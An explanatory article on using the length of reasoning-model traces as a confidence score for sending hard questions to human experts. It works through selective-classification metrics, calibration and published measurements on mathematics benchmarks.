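# Reasoning-trace length as a signal for deferring hard questions from language models to human experts

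## How a confidence score decides which questions go to a person

Reasoning-trace length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Since early 2025, several groups of researchers have found that these models tend to write longer traces when their answers are wrong than when they are right. Length can therefore serve as a rough measure of confidence, and a system can use it for deferral by returning the model's answer when the trace is short and sending the question to a human expert when it is long.

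Deferral matters most where almost no error is acceptable. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, point out that many risk-sensitive fields expect error rates near 0%, which even the best reasoning models may not reach. A model that is right 97% of the time gives 30 wrong answers in every 1,000. Because these look much like the correct ones, an expert has to check all 1,000 to be sure, and the model saves little work. If a confidence score places most of the 30 among the 100 most doubtful answers, the expert can check just those 100, leaving only a few errors in the other 900. Zellinger and Thomson got roughly this result using trace length, raising one model's accuracy from 97% to over 99% on hard questions from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

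### Reasoning models and their traces

A language model produces text one token at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over all the tokens that could come next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. This training is called reasoning post-training because it comes after the long first stage in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do it. Developers can run reinforcement learning on large collections of mathematical and scientific problems, rewarding the model for right answers, or they can train a model to imitate traces from an existing reasoning model.

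The traces averaged around ten thousand tokens for two of the models that Zellinger and Thomson ran on hard mathematics. Their counts include the final answer, but this should make little difference when the working takes up nearly all of the output.

Trace length can be measured from one ordinary run with the ordinary prompt, because the model writes the trace anyway and somebody only has to count the tokens. Other confidence measures need more. Asking the model how sure it is means changing the prompt, and Devic and colleagues note that the replies are sensitive to how the request is worded. Computing the probability that the model gave to its own output requires access to the token probabilities. Putting the same question to the model several times and seeing how often the answers agree takes several times the computation. Trace length can be used even when a service hides the trace, as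 long as it reports the token count.

Long traces are associated with wrong answers because models tend to reason longer on difficult questions. This is consistent with earlier experiments in which making a model reason for longer raised its accuracy, since those experiments lengthened the reasoning on easy and hard questions alike. Zellinger and Thomson, who cite the experiments, compare the pattern to a hospital that gives its strongest medication to its sickest patients, who die more often than the rest even though the medication may be helping them. Cutting a trace short would therefore not be expected to correct the answer.

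### From a score to a threshold

A confidence score is a number assigned to each answer, higher for answers that deserve more trust. Longer traces signal less trustworthy answers, so the score is minus the token count. If the trace has at most *T* tokens, where *T* is a chosen deferral threshold, the system returns the model's answer. Otherwise, it sends the question to the expert.

The idea is older than language models. In 1957, C. K. Chow studied machines with an option to reject an input, and his later paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rejection rule and related the probability of error to the probability of rejection. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) worked out theoretical limits on that trade-off. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) extended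 the method to deep networks and could guarantee a 2% error rate on the image benchmark ImageNet if the network answered for only about 60% of the images. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. Papers in this tradition call the share of inputs that the model answers "coverage" and the error rate on those inputs "selective risk".

Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that a confidence score used for this purpose only has to rank answers coherently. They were defending their use of the largest value in the network's output layer, which some researchers refuse to treat as a probability. The same argument applies to trace length, which is not a probability.

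Zellinger and Thomson choose the threshold *T* from the distribution of trace lengths. If the expert can take 10% of the questions, *T* is the 90% quantile, the length that 90% of the traces do not exceed. With 500 questions, *T* is the length of the 450th trace in order from shortest to longest, and the questions with the 50 longer traces go to the expert (ties aside). This method needs no answer key, but it controls only the expert's workload, not how many errors get through. A threshold set on last month's questions will defer 10% of this month's only if the trace lengths have the same distribution.

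### A worked example with six questions

Suppose a model answers six questions. It gets four right, with reasoning traces of 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000 tokens, and two wrong, with traces of 6,000 and 12,000 tokens.

The usual measure of how well length separates right answers from wrong ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers that a threshold accepts against the share of wrong answers that it accepts, as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly picked wrong answer ranks as less certain than a randomly picked right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here, two wrong answers and four right ones make 8 pairs. The wrong answer with 12 thousand tokens has a longer trace than all four right ones, and the wrong answer with 6 thousand has a longer trace than all but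 the right answer with 8 thousand. So length orders 7 of the 8 pairs correctly, and the AUROC is 7/8, or about 0.88.

What a user cares about is the errors that remain after deferral, and there are two ways to count them. The deferral rate *r* (some papers call it the rejection rate) is the share of all questions that go to the expert. The conditional error rate *E(r)* is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model still answers. The system error rate takes all questions as its base and includes whatever the expert gets wrong:

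system error rate = (1 − *r*) × *E(r)* + *r* × *h*

where *h* is the expert's error rate on the questions that reach them. Zellinger and Thomson assume an expert who answers instantly and perfectly, so that *h* is zero. For the six questions that assumption gives the following figures.

| Traces sent to the expert (thousand tokens) | Deferral rate | Conditional error rate | System error rate, perfect expert |
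|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 2 in 6 (33%) | 2 in 6 (33%) |
| 12 | 17% | 1 in 5 (20%) | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| 12 and 8 | 33% | 1 in 4 (25%) | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| 12, 8 and 6 | 50% | 0 in 3 (0%) | 0 in 6 (0%) |

Deferring the question with the longest trace removes an error, which lowers both the system error rate and the conditional error rate. Deferring the second longest uses the expert's time on a question that the model had right. The system error rate doesn't change, and the conditional error rate rises because the one remaining mistake is now among four answers instead of five. Deferring by length can reach that mistake only after deferring the right answer with 8 thousand tokens.

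Zellinger and Thomson report conditional figures because these do not improve automatically as more questions go to the expert. With a perfect expert, the system error rate falls even if questions are deferred at random, and it reaches zero at a deferral rate of 100%, where the model contributes nothing. The system error rate is still the figure that matters when deciding whether to deploy such a system, but it is a weak measure of the score's quality.

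The accuracy-rejection curve plots the conditional accuracy, *A(r)* = 1 − *E(r)*, against the deferral rate. AUARC, the area under that curve, is the mean conditional accuracy over a range of deferral rates. Over the four rows of the table, the mean is 0.80. Random deferral would on average leave the accuracy at 0.67 in every row, and an ideal order, with both wrong answers deferred first, would give a mean of 0.87. The range matters when comparing papers, because Zellinger and Thomson average over deferral rates from 0% to 20%, whereas others integrate over the whole curve.

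AUARC mixes the model's accuracy with the quality of its confidence score, so a model that is right 97% of the time gets about 0.97 even if the score is pure noise. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) mention this bias in their review of the metrics in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, and they measure how far a curve falls short of the best possible one. If the model's error rate before any deferral is *e*, a perfect ranking sends only wrong answers to the expert until none is left. At a deferral rate *r* below *e*, the error rate among the remaining answers is (*e* − *r*)/(1 − *r*), and it is zero from *e* onward. A model with 3% errors would therefore need to defer only 3% of its questions to remove them all. Real scores require more deferrals, and the excess is a fair measure of how much expert time goes to answers that were already right.

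AUROC does not depend on the model's overall accuracy in this way, which makes it better for comparing scores across models and datasets. But it gives every pair equal weight, while a deferral rule acts only on the longest traces. In the six-question example, if the right answer with 8 thousand tokens had taken 15 thousand, the AUROC would drop to 6/8, and deferring the longest trace would raise the conditional error rate to 2 in 5. If instead the right answer with 5 thousand tokens had taken 7 thousand, the AUROC would also be 6/8, but deferring the longest trace would lower the conditional error rate to 1 in 5, as in the table. Two scores with the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are when an expert has time for only one question in six.

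### Ranking and calibration

All of these calculations used only the order of the traces. Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between a stated probability of being right and the observed share of right answers. Rabanser and Papernot define a score as perfectly calibrated if, for every level *t*, a share *t* of the answers with score *t* is right. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. The common summary is the expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping answers by stated confidence, taking the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on larger groups.

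A confidence score can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and vice versa. Devic and colleagues construct two extreme cases on a dataset where the model is right 70% of the time. The first score is 0.7 for every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but it gives no reason to send one question to the expert rather than another. The second score is 0.6 for every right answer and 0.5 for every wrong one. Its calibration error is large, at 0.43, but a threshold of 0.55 would send the expert all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Devic and colleagues therefore prefer AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

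Recalibration therefore does little for deferral. If we convert the six trace lengths into calibrated probabilities, with longer traces always getting lower ones, the trace with 12 thousand tokens still goes to the expert first and the right answer with 8 thousand still goes second. Rabanser and Papernot prove that any correction which preserves the order of the scores also preserves the set of accepted answers at each deferral rate. They also tested this on image classifiers. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, clearly lowered the calibration error but left the distance from the ideal curve largely unchanged. It can change the order slightly, so it may have a small effect. Averaging five separately trained networks did narrow the distance, because it changed which answers were rated as doubtful. Their main experiments were on images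 and synthetic data, but the argument about order does not depend on the kind of model.

Calibration is necessary for promising an error rate. A ranking and a count are enough to send one question in ten to an expert, but promising that at most one accepted answer in a hundred will be wrong requires knowing how the frequency of errors varies with the score. A token count alone doesn't provide this, so someone has to measure the relationship on questions with known answers, and it has to hold for later questions too.

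Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a small model to read reports of randomized trials and classify an outcome as significantly increased, significantly decreased or neither. The model writes no reasoning trace, but the probability it gives for each label can be used in the same way. A reviewer accepts the confident answers and checks the rest by hand. On 1,218 test questions, the error rate was 7.3% over all answers and 2.6% among the 80% most confident. A reviewer who checked the other 243 answers would have seen 64 of the 89 errors. The lower error rate among the confident answers comes from how the score ranks them. The calibration error of 0.017 would let the reviewer estimate the remaining errors without an answer key, at least for trials like those in the test. Li did not measure calibration on other kinds of documents.

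Li found no errors among the 427 most confident answers, which made up 35% of the total. For anyone who needs an error rate near zero, this may not be enough evidence. If *n* independent answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 0.7% for 427 answers. These answers were also not fully independent, since many of the questions concerned the same article. Even with independent answers, it takes about 300 accepted answers without an error to support a claim that the error rate is at most 1%, and about 3,000 to support a claim of 0.1%.

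## The first measurements: wrong answers follow longer traces

Researchers could study the link between trace length and errors closely once the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, because anyone could read the model's traces. OpenAI had released o1 in September 2024 but kept its traces hidden. Dimakis (2025) observed that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces for wrong answers than for right ones on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from an American mathematics competition. Devic and colleagues attribute the finding to Dimakis and list several groups that confirmed it, including Ballon and colleagues (2025), who studied OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini.

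In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) extended the measurement to easier questions. They collected 50 traces for each of the 30 AIME problems and one for each question in MATH500 (a selection from MATH) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). On all three sets, traces that led to wrong answers were longer on average.

Wang and colleagues (2025) had reported that wrong answers were longer in o1-style models, and Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested whether this held in other models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Their models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion, and all derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They ran the models on six sets of mathematics problems, ten times on the three smallest sets and three times on the others. The repeats matter because one lucky answer on a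 set of 30 problems raises accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. In nearly all models, wrong responses tended to be longer, and the pattern was clearest above 10,000 tokens. It was also stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation. Hochlehnert and colleagues present these results as histograms of response length and do not report an AUROC.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) looked beyond mathematics in *Thinking Out Loud*. They tested eight models, five of them reasoning models, on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-diamond and 1,500 questions from SuperGPQA, which covers many graduate disciplines. The models gave a confidence score with each answer. Accuracy fell as the traces grew longer. Stated confidence also fell, most sharply in DeepSeek-R1. In the smaller models, calibration got somewhat worse beyond 10,000 tokens, possibly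 because their stated confidence fell less than their accuracy.

### Hard questions and bad attempts

Two effects can produce this pattern. One is that hard questions tend to get both long traces and wrong answers. The other is that when a model attempts the same question several times, the longer attempts can be wrong more often, even though the difficulty is the same.

The effect of difficulty on trace length is easiest to see when researchers control problem size. In *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025), the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, although a closer analysis of o3-mini showed that the increase was not steady. In *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark that requires models to combine information spread over long texts, longer inputs led to longer traces. Among inputs of the same length, longer traces were still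 associated with wrong answers. The paper suggests this is partly because harder problems both lengthen the trace and lower the chance of a right answer.

Whole sets of questions differ in a similar way. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) measured the accuracy and average output length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. These are some of the results, with one answer per question.

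| Question set | Average output (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11,382 | 36.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 8,683 | 50.6% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 7,762 | 52.0% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 7,414 | 66.3% |
| Minerva (quantitative problems) | 5,034 | 40.8% |
| MathQA (mathematical word problems) | 3,442 | 83.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 2,126 | 68.3% |
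| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 1,528 | 66.3% |

The set with the longest outputs had the lowest accuracy, and the set with the highest accuracy had fairly short outputs. But the model was equally accurate on AMC and MMLU, even though its outputs were almost five times as long on AMC. A threshold of 5,000 tokens would presumably send many AMC questions to the expert but few MMLU questions. Length seems to be a better guide to difficulty among questions of one kind than across subjects.

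Differences between sets also affect the histograms from Hochlehnert and colleagues, which pool all six sets. For instance, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 got 84.9% right on MATH500 and 28.7% on AIME 2024. If it also writes more on AIME problems, wrong answers in the pool would have longer traces on average even if length were unrelated to correctness within either set.

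To hold difficulty fixed, Yi and colleagues compared answers to the same problem. They took 150 problems, 30 from each of five mathematics sets, and sampled ten answers per problem from each of two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They dropped problems whose ten answers were all right or all wrong, since these allow no comparison. On the remaining problems, wrong answers averaged 5,541 more tokens than right ones for the smaller model and 5,910 more for the larger. That is a big difference for a model whose outputs on AMC average 7,414 tokens.

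How useful such a gap is depends on how much the lengths vary. Suppose the lengths of right and wrong answers to a question both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by Δ. Then

AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A gap of 5,500 tokens gives an AUROC of 0.83 if σ is 4,000 tokens, but only 0.69 if σ is 8,000. A difference in averages, which is what most of the early studies report, therefore does not settle how well a threshold would work.

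Accuracy on a single question can also rise with trace length before it falls. Marjanović and colleagues sorted the 50 traces for each AIME problem into five groups by length and computed the accuracy of each group. On several problems, accuracy rose with length to a peak and then fell. Each group averaged ten traces, so the curve for any one problem is noisy, but the same shape appeared when they rescaled the lengths for each problem to run from 0 to 1 and combined all 30 problems. They call the best range of lengths the "sweet spot", and they later found one in two other reasoning models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. An unusually short trace can therefore also be a sign of a wrong answer, which a rule that defers only long traces will miss.

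They also gave DeepSeek-R1 multiplication problems of increasing size. It always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits, whatever the length of the trace, and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve. Accuracy rose and then fell with trace length only for numbers of seven to eleven digits. If a model can never solve a question, comparing the lengths of its attempts gives no warning, because all of them are wrong. These are the questions where an expert is most needed, and deferring them by length has to rely on differences in trace length between questions.

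A system that defers after a single attempt cannot tell whether the trace is long because the question is hard or because the attempt went badly. A trace of 15,000 tokens may be typical for a very hard question or unusually long for a moderate one. Both are reasons to distrust the answer, so both contribute to the AUROC, but the best remedy may differ. A second attempt could be enough after a bad one on a moderate question, while a question beyond the model's ability needs the expert.

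### Why longer reasoning can still raise accuracy

None of these results show that long reasoning causes errors. A better test is to make a model reason for longer and see how its accuracy changes. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, includes such a test with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Higher settings tend to produce longer traces, and they improved performance on all the medical datasets except PubMedQA and MedHALT-NOTA. The paper concludes that models reason for longer when questions are harder or when they don't know the answer, and that the extra reasoning doesn't cause the errors.

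In Zellinger and Thomson's hospital comparison, raising the effort is like giving every patient a stronger dose, not only the sickest. Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions at two effort settings.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 2,000 tokens, 90 right | 7,000 tokens, 95 right |
| Hard questions | 6,000 tokens, 40 right | 15,000 tokens, 55 right |
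| Overall accuracy | 65% | 75% |

At either effort setting, the longer traces more often end in wrong answers, yet raising the effort improves accuracy on both kinds of question. A deferral threshold also has to be chosen for a particular setting, because in this example one of 5,000 tokens defers exactly the hard questions at low effort but every question at high effort.

Experiments that shorten the reasoning are consistent with this. When Hochlehnert and colleagues lowered their models' token limit, accuracy fell. Marjanović and colleagues instead stopped DeepSeek-R1 after a fixed number of tokens on GSM8K and prompted it to answer from the unfinished trace. The model used 1,388 tokens on average without a limit, and cutting this by nearly half did not substantially reduce accuracy. Much of the reasoning on these easy questions was unnecessary, but removing it only saved computation.

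Extra reasoning does not always help, however. In *Oolong*, higher effort settings helped GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, only on shorter inputs. Beyond 64,000 tokens the settings made little difference, and at 256,000 the high setting did slightly worse than the low one.

The sweet spot comes from traces that the model ended on its own, so it doesn't necessarily show that reasoning past a certain point does harm. Marjanović and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that more time to reason is useless. They suggest that a trace could become both long and wrong because the model takes a wrong approach and keeps trying without success, or because it finds the right answer and then rejects it while checking. Stopping the model early would help only in the second case.

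### Traces that run into the token limit

The pattern may simply reflect the cap that researchers usually place on the number of tokens a model can generate. If a trace reaches the cap, the model cannot give an answer, and the grader marks the question wrong. The longest traces would then be wrong even if length carried no other information. If the cap explains the pattern, length would add little to deferral, because a system can detect a missing answer and send the question to the expert without counting tokens.

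Hochlehnert and colleagues considered this objection. They allowed most of their models 32,768 tokens, and responses close to that limit were almost always wrong. But among complete responses that ended well below the limit, longer ones were also wrong more often, so the limit cannot be the only cause. They do not report how much of the overall difference comes from truncated responses.

Other results also make the limit an unlikely explanation. Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens and saw no excessively long traces from DeepSeek-R1, yet its accuracy still fell with length. On GSM8K, the same model wrote longer traces for its wrong answers even though its traces averaged only 1,388 tokens, far below the limit. The GSM8K result is weaker than it looks, because the model makes few errors on easy questions, so a few very long traces can raise the average length of its wrong answers.

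The objection is stronger against the gap of 5,500 to 5,900 tokens between attempts at the same problem. Yi and colleagues do not give a token limit for that experiment, but their main evaluations stopped at 16,000 tokens. In one of their examples with a 16,000-token limit, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's output degenerated into fragments and repetitions of "wait". If the same limit applied to the comparison, some of the gap may reflect how often the models got stuck this way.

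### A weaker result on very hard questions

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2025) examined how well several features of reasoning traces predict whether an answer is right, and found length to be a weaker signal than later tests did. Devic and colleagues, who argue for using length, point out that this study covered only two models and two datasets, and that accuracy on one of the datasets was below 10%. In their own tests, on six reasoning models and ten datasets of varied difficulty, length was a substantially better predictor.

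There are two reasons to expect a weak result when a model gets almost everything wrong. If nearly all the questions are too hard for it, they differ less in difficulty, so there is less variation that trace length could reflect. Having few right answers also makes the AUROC imprecise. With 8 right answers out of 100 and a true AUROC of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.1, so a measured value of 0.5 or 0.9 would not be very surprising.

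A weak signal does little harm in practice when the model gets most of the questions wrong. A model that is right 8% of the time would have to defer 92 of every 100 questions to the expert even if its confidence score were perfect.

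## Deferring by trace length on hard mathematics questions

The early studies compared the average lengths of right and wrong answers, which doesn't show how many errors a length threshold would catch. In July 2025, Zellinger and Thomson measured this directly by giving three reasoning models 500 hard mathematics questions, deferring the questions with the longest outputs, and computing the accuracy of the remaining answers. They call this system "Ask". A variant, "Fail Fast, or Ask", puts a faster model in front of the reasoning model to save time. The experiment assumed a human expert who is always right, so no real expert took part.

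### The questions and the models

The questions come from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025). MATH labels its problems by difficulty from 1 to 5. Zellinger and Thomson kept only problems with numerical answers, which are easier to grade, and drew 500 each from levels 1, 3 and 5. The "Ask" experiment uses the 500 from level 5.

All the questions come from the training split of MATH, which offered more hard problems than the test split. Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge that the models may have seen similar questions in training. Besides affecting accuracy, this could make trace length better at separating right answers from wrong ones here than on new questions, because a model that remembers a solution will probably write a short trace and get the answer right.

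The three models were Qwen3 235B-A22B from Alibaba, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's o3. Zellinger and Thomson ran them through commercial services with the default sampling settings. They prompted each model to reason step by step and end with a number. The results without deferral are below, with error counts calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Error rate | Errors in 500 | Average output (tokens) |
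|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 2.8% | 14 | 10,800 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.8% | 29 | 9,800 |
| o3 | 3.8% | 19 | 2,200 |

Token limits complicated some of the earlier studies, but the 100,000-token limit here is unlikely to matter. *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (Zellinger, 2026), a thesis that reprints the experiment, plots accuracy against output length only up to about 35,000 tokens for Qwen3, 30,000 for DeepSeek-R1 and 14,000 for o3.

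Those plots use local linear regression, which estimates the accuracy at each trace length by fitting a straight line to the answers with traces of similar length. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, accuracy stayed roughly flat as traces got longer, then fell steeply. For o3, the flat part was longer and the fall smaller. We expect the first deferrals to catch the most errors, because they remove the answers with the longest traces, where accuracy is lowest. Once the threshold reaches the flat part of the curve, further deferrals should do little better than picking questions at random.

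### How many errors the threshold caught

Zellinger and Thomson raised the share of questions deferred to the expert from 0% to 20% and computed the accuracy of the remaining answers at each step. Deferring 20% of questions raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 94% to 97%, and deferring only 7.5% achieved most of that gain, about 2 percentage points. Qwen3's error rate fell from about 3% to about 1% when 7.5% of questions were deferred. Deferral did not improve o3's accuracy.

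The paper gives Qwen3's final error rate as "less than 1%" in the abstract and 1% in the results, both at a deferral rate of 7.5%, and as 0.5% in the conclusion, with no deferral rate attached. These figures can all be correct. Deferring 7.5% of 500 questions leaves about 462, and four errors among 462 answers is 0.87%, which is less than 1% and also rounds to 1%. No whole number of errors among 462 rounds to 0.5%, but two errors among the 400 answers left at a deferral rate of 20% is exactly 0.5%. The 0.5% probably refers to that deferral rate, because the same sentence of the conclusion gives DeepSeek-R1's error rate as 3%, which is its value at 20%. The paper does not confirm this.

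The table below converts the percentages into counts to make it easier to see what the expert's time achieves. All of its figures are calculated from the published rates, so the counts for DeepSeek-R1 and o3 could be off by one or two. The random-deferral column gives the average number of errors that would remain if the same number of questions went to the expert regardless of trace length.

| Model and deferral rate | Questions deferred | Errors left, random deferral | Errors left, deferral by length | Errors caught | Right answers deferred |
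|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 7.5% | 38 | 13 | at most 4 | at least 10 | at most 28 |
| Qwen3, 20% | 100 | 11 | 2, if the 0.5% applies here | 12 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7.5% | 38 | 27 | about 18 | about 11 | about 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20% | 100 | 23 | about 12 | about 17 | about 83 |
| o3, 20% | 100 | 15 | about 15 | about 4 | about 96 |

When 7.5% of questions are deferred by trace length, at least one in four of the deferred questions is one that Qwen3 got wrong, compared with one in 36 under random deferral. A perfect deferral signal would select only the 14 questions that Qwen3 got wrong. Deferring by length sends the expert 38 questions to catch at least 10 of those 14, so the expert spends time on up to 28 answers that were already right.

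A long trace therefore usually doesn't mean a wrong answer, even for Qwen3. Up to 74% of its answers with the longest 7.5% of outputs were right, compared with 97% of all its answers. *U-Space* (2026) reports the same limitation in newer data pooled from three models. The lengths of right and wrong answers overlap substantially, and the paper concludes that length is useful in aggregate but not sufficient for judging a single answer. A deferral system can still use length because it only has to find a group of questions where errors are common enough to justify an expert's time.

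The returns diminish quickly, as the regression curves suggested. DeepSeek-R1's first 38 deferrals caught about 11 errors, or one in every three or four. The next 62 caught about 6, or one in ten. That is still better than deferring at random, since about 4% of the answers remaining after the first 38 deferrals were wrong. But catching each further error takes the expert about three times as much work. For Qwen3, the next 62 deferrals would catch only about two more errors if the 0.5% figure does refer to a deferral rate of 20%.

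The areas under the curves, which average conditional accuracy over deferral rates from 0% to 20%, agree with these results. They were 0.99 for Qwen3, 0.96 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.96 for o3, compared with accuracies of 0.972, 0.942 and 0.962 without deferral. Allowing for rounding, deferral raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points each for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and by at most 0.3 points for o3.

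### The uncertainty in such small counts

Trace length almost certainly carries information about errors for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. If length were unrelated to correctness, the chance that 38 deferrals would include 10 or more of Qwen3's 14 errors would be less than one in a hundred million. For DeepSeek-R1, the chance of catching 11 of 29 errors would be below one in ten thousand.

The paper does not report Qwen3's AUROC, but the counts also give a lower bound for it. If 10 of the 38 deferred answers were wrong, each of those 10 had a longer output than all 458 right answers that were not deferred. This puts 4,580 of the 6,804 pairs of wrong and right answers in the correct order, so the AUROC is at least 0.67. If two of the 62 next-longest answers were also wrong, as the 0.5% figure suggests, the AUROC is at least 0.79.

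The error rate after deferral is much less certain. For four errors in 462 answers, the exact 95% binomial interval is 0.2% to 2.2%, so the true error rate could be twice the 1% that the paper reports. For DeepSeek-R1's 12 errors in 400 answers at a deferral rate of 20%, the interval is 1.6% to 5.2%. By the same standard as the 3/*n* rule for error-free samples, four errors would support a claim of "at most 1%" only among more than 900 accepted answers. The experiment therefore does not show that Qwen3 with deferral achieves an error rate near zero.

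These intervals also assume that the deferral rate was fixed in advance. Zellinger and Thomson single out 7.5% from a curve computed on all 500 questions, although they set the thresholds by output length alone and did not fit them to the errors. A rate that stands out on one sample will often do somewhat worse on another. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, they tuned systems that pass questions from a small model to a large one, choosing the thresholds on 250 questions and measuring performance on the other 250. They describe no such split for "Ask". Splitting the questions would have left only about seven Qwen3 errors in each half, so a larger set of new questions would be a better remedy. With 5,000 questions and the same error rate, there would be 140 errors.

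Grading is another possible source of error. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, the answers were graded by Llama 3.1 405B, a non-reasoning model from Meta. The paper describes the grading prompt as containing the reference answer, but the template printed in its appendix has places only for the problem and the proposed solution. The printed template may be incomplete. If it is accurate, Llama graded without an answer key, and it got 30.6% of the 500 questions wrong when it answered them itself. Even a few grading mistakes would matter when there are only 14 errors. They could also exaggerate the value of length if the grader wrongly rejected right answers mostly on the hardest questions, where the traces are longest.

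The experiment covers only competition problems with numeric answers, so it gives no direct evidence about fields such as medicine or law, where a near-zero error rate would be most valuable and an expert's answer may be open to dispute.

### Why deferral did not help o3

Zellinger and Thomson suspect the difference comes from training. The technical reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 describe fairly simple reinforcement learning, while OpenAI has not published how it optimizes its models' reasoning. If OpenAI trained o3 to use tokens sparingly, for example, that could weaken the link between trace length and question difficulty. They present this as speculation, and the experiment cannot test it because the three models differ in many other ways.

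*A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) found that o1 used similar numbers of reasoning tokens for right and wrong answers within a task, although the numbers differed greatly between tasks. This is some independent support for the idea that length is a weaker signal in OpenAI's larger models. However, the researchers derived the token counts from a rule they devised themselves.

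*MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of problems that ask for a mathematical construction, found that accuracy fell steadily with output length for o1-mini and Google's Flash-Thinking. The curve for the larger o1 was less regular, with a bump at around 40,000 tokens, where accuracy was 35%. The bump consisted of answers that o1 had corrected after the first round, because the test gave models feedback and another try when they formatted a solution incorrectly. Ballon and colleagues also found that accuracy fell with length for o1-mini and o3-mini, so OpenAI's training does not remove the pattern from all of its models.

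Alternatively, there may have been a modest effect in o3 that the experiment was too small to show. A flat accuracy curve means that the longest fifth of the outputs contained about 4 of the 19 errors, the number expected by chance. The table shows the binomial probability that four or fewer of the 19 errors would fall in the longest fifth if length were informative, depending on the true share of errors there.

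| True share of errors in the longest fifth | Chance of catching 4 or fewer of 19 |
|---|---|
| 20% (length is uninformative) | 67% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 40% | 7% |
| 59% (as in DeepSeek-R1, 17 of 29) | 0.1% |

An effect as strong as DeepSeek-R1's would almost certainly have shown up for o3, but one that raised the share of errors in the longest fifth from 20% to 30% could easily have been missed. The regression curve for o3 makes a modest effect more plausible, because accuracy declined somewhat at the longest outputs. Length was probably a worse signal for o3 than for the other two models on these questions, though it may still have been of some use.

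Zellinger and Thomson's token counts may also have hidden part of the signal, because they include the visible solution. This hardly matters for the two models with very long outputs, but o3 averaged only 2,200 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, which writes no separate trace, used 978 tokens on the same questions. If o3's visible solutions were half as long as Llama's, they would make up more than a fifth of its output, and their length may have little to do with how difficult the question was for the model. Counting only the reasoning tokens would be an easy way to check this.

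Zellinger and Thomson note that o3's lack of a usable score puts it at a disadvantage if no other measure of confidence is available. Before deferral, o3 was clearly ahead of DeepSeek-R1, with 19 errors against 29. With 100 questions deferred by length, DeepSeek-R1 had about 12 errors left and o3 about 15. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, but DeepSeek-R1 had at least caught up.

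### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with models released in 2026. Zellinger's thesis contains the same three models and the same numbers. There are newer results on whether wrong answers still have longer traces, and a few on what happens when a system rejects long traces.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant comparison for current models. It introduces HorizonMath, a set of 113 mathematical problems, all but ten of them unsolved. A program checks each proposed solution, for instance by comparing a formula with a known numerical value to many digits. For all seven models compared, wrong attempts used more tokens on average than right ones.

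| Model | Problems solved (of 113) | Average tokens, right | Average tokens, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 18,400 | 39,900 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 30,100 | 40,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 16,300 | 23,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 43,800 | 82,400 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 24,700 | 63,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 18,200 | 62,100 |
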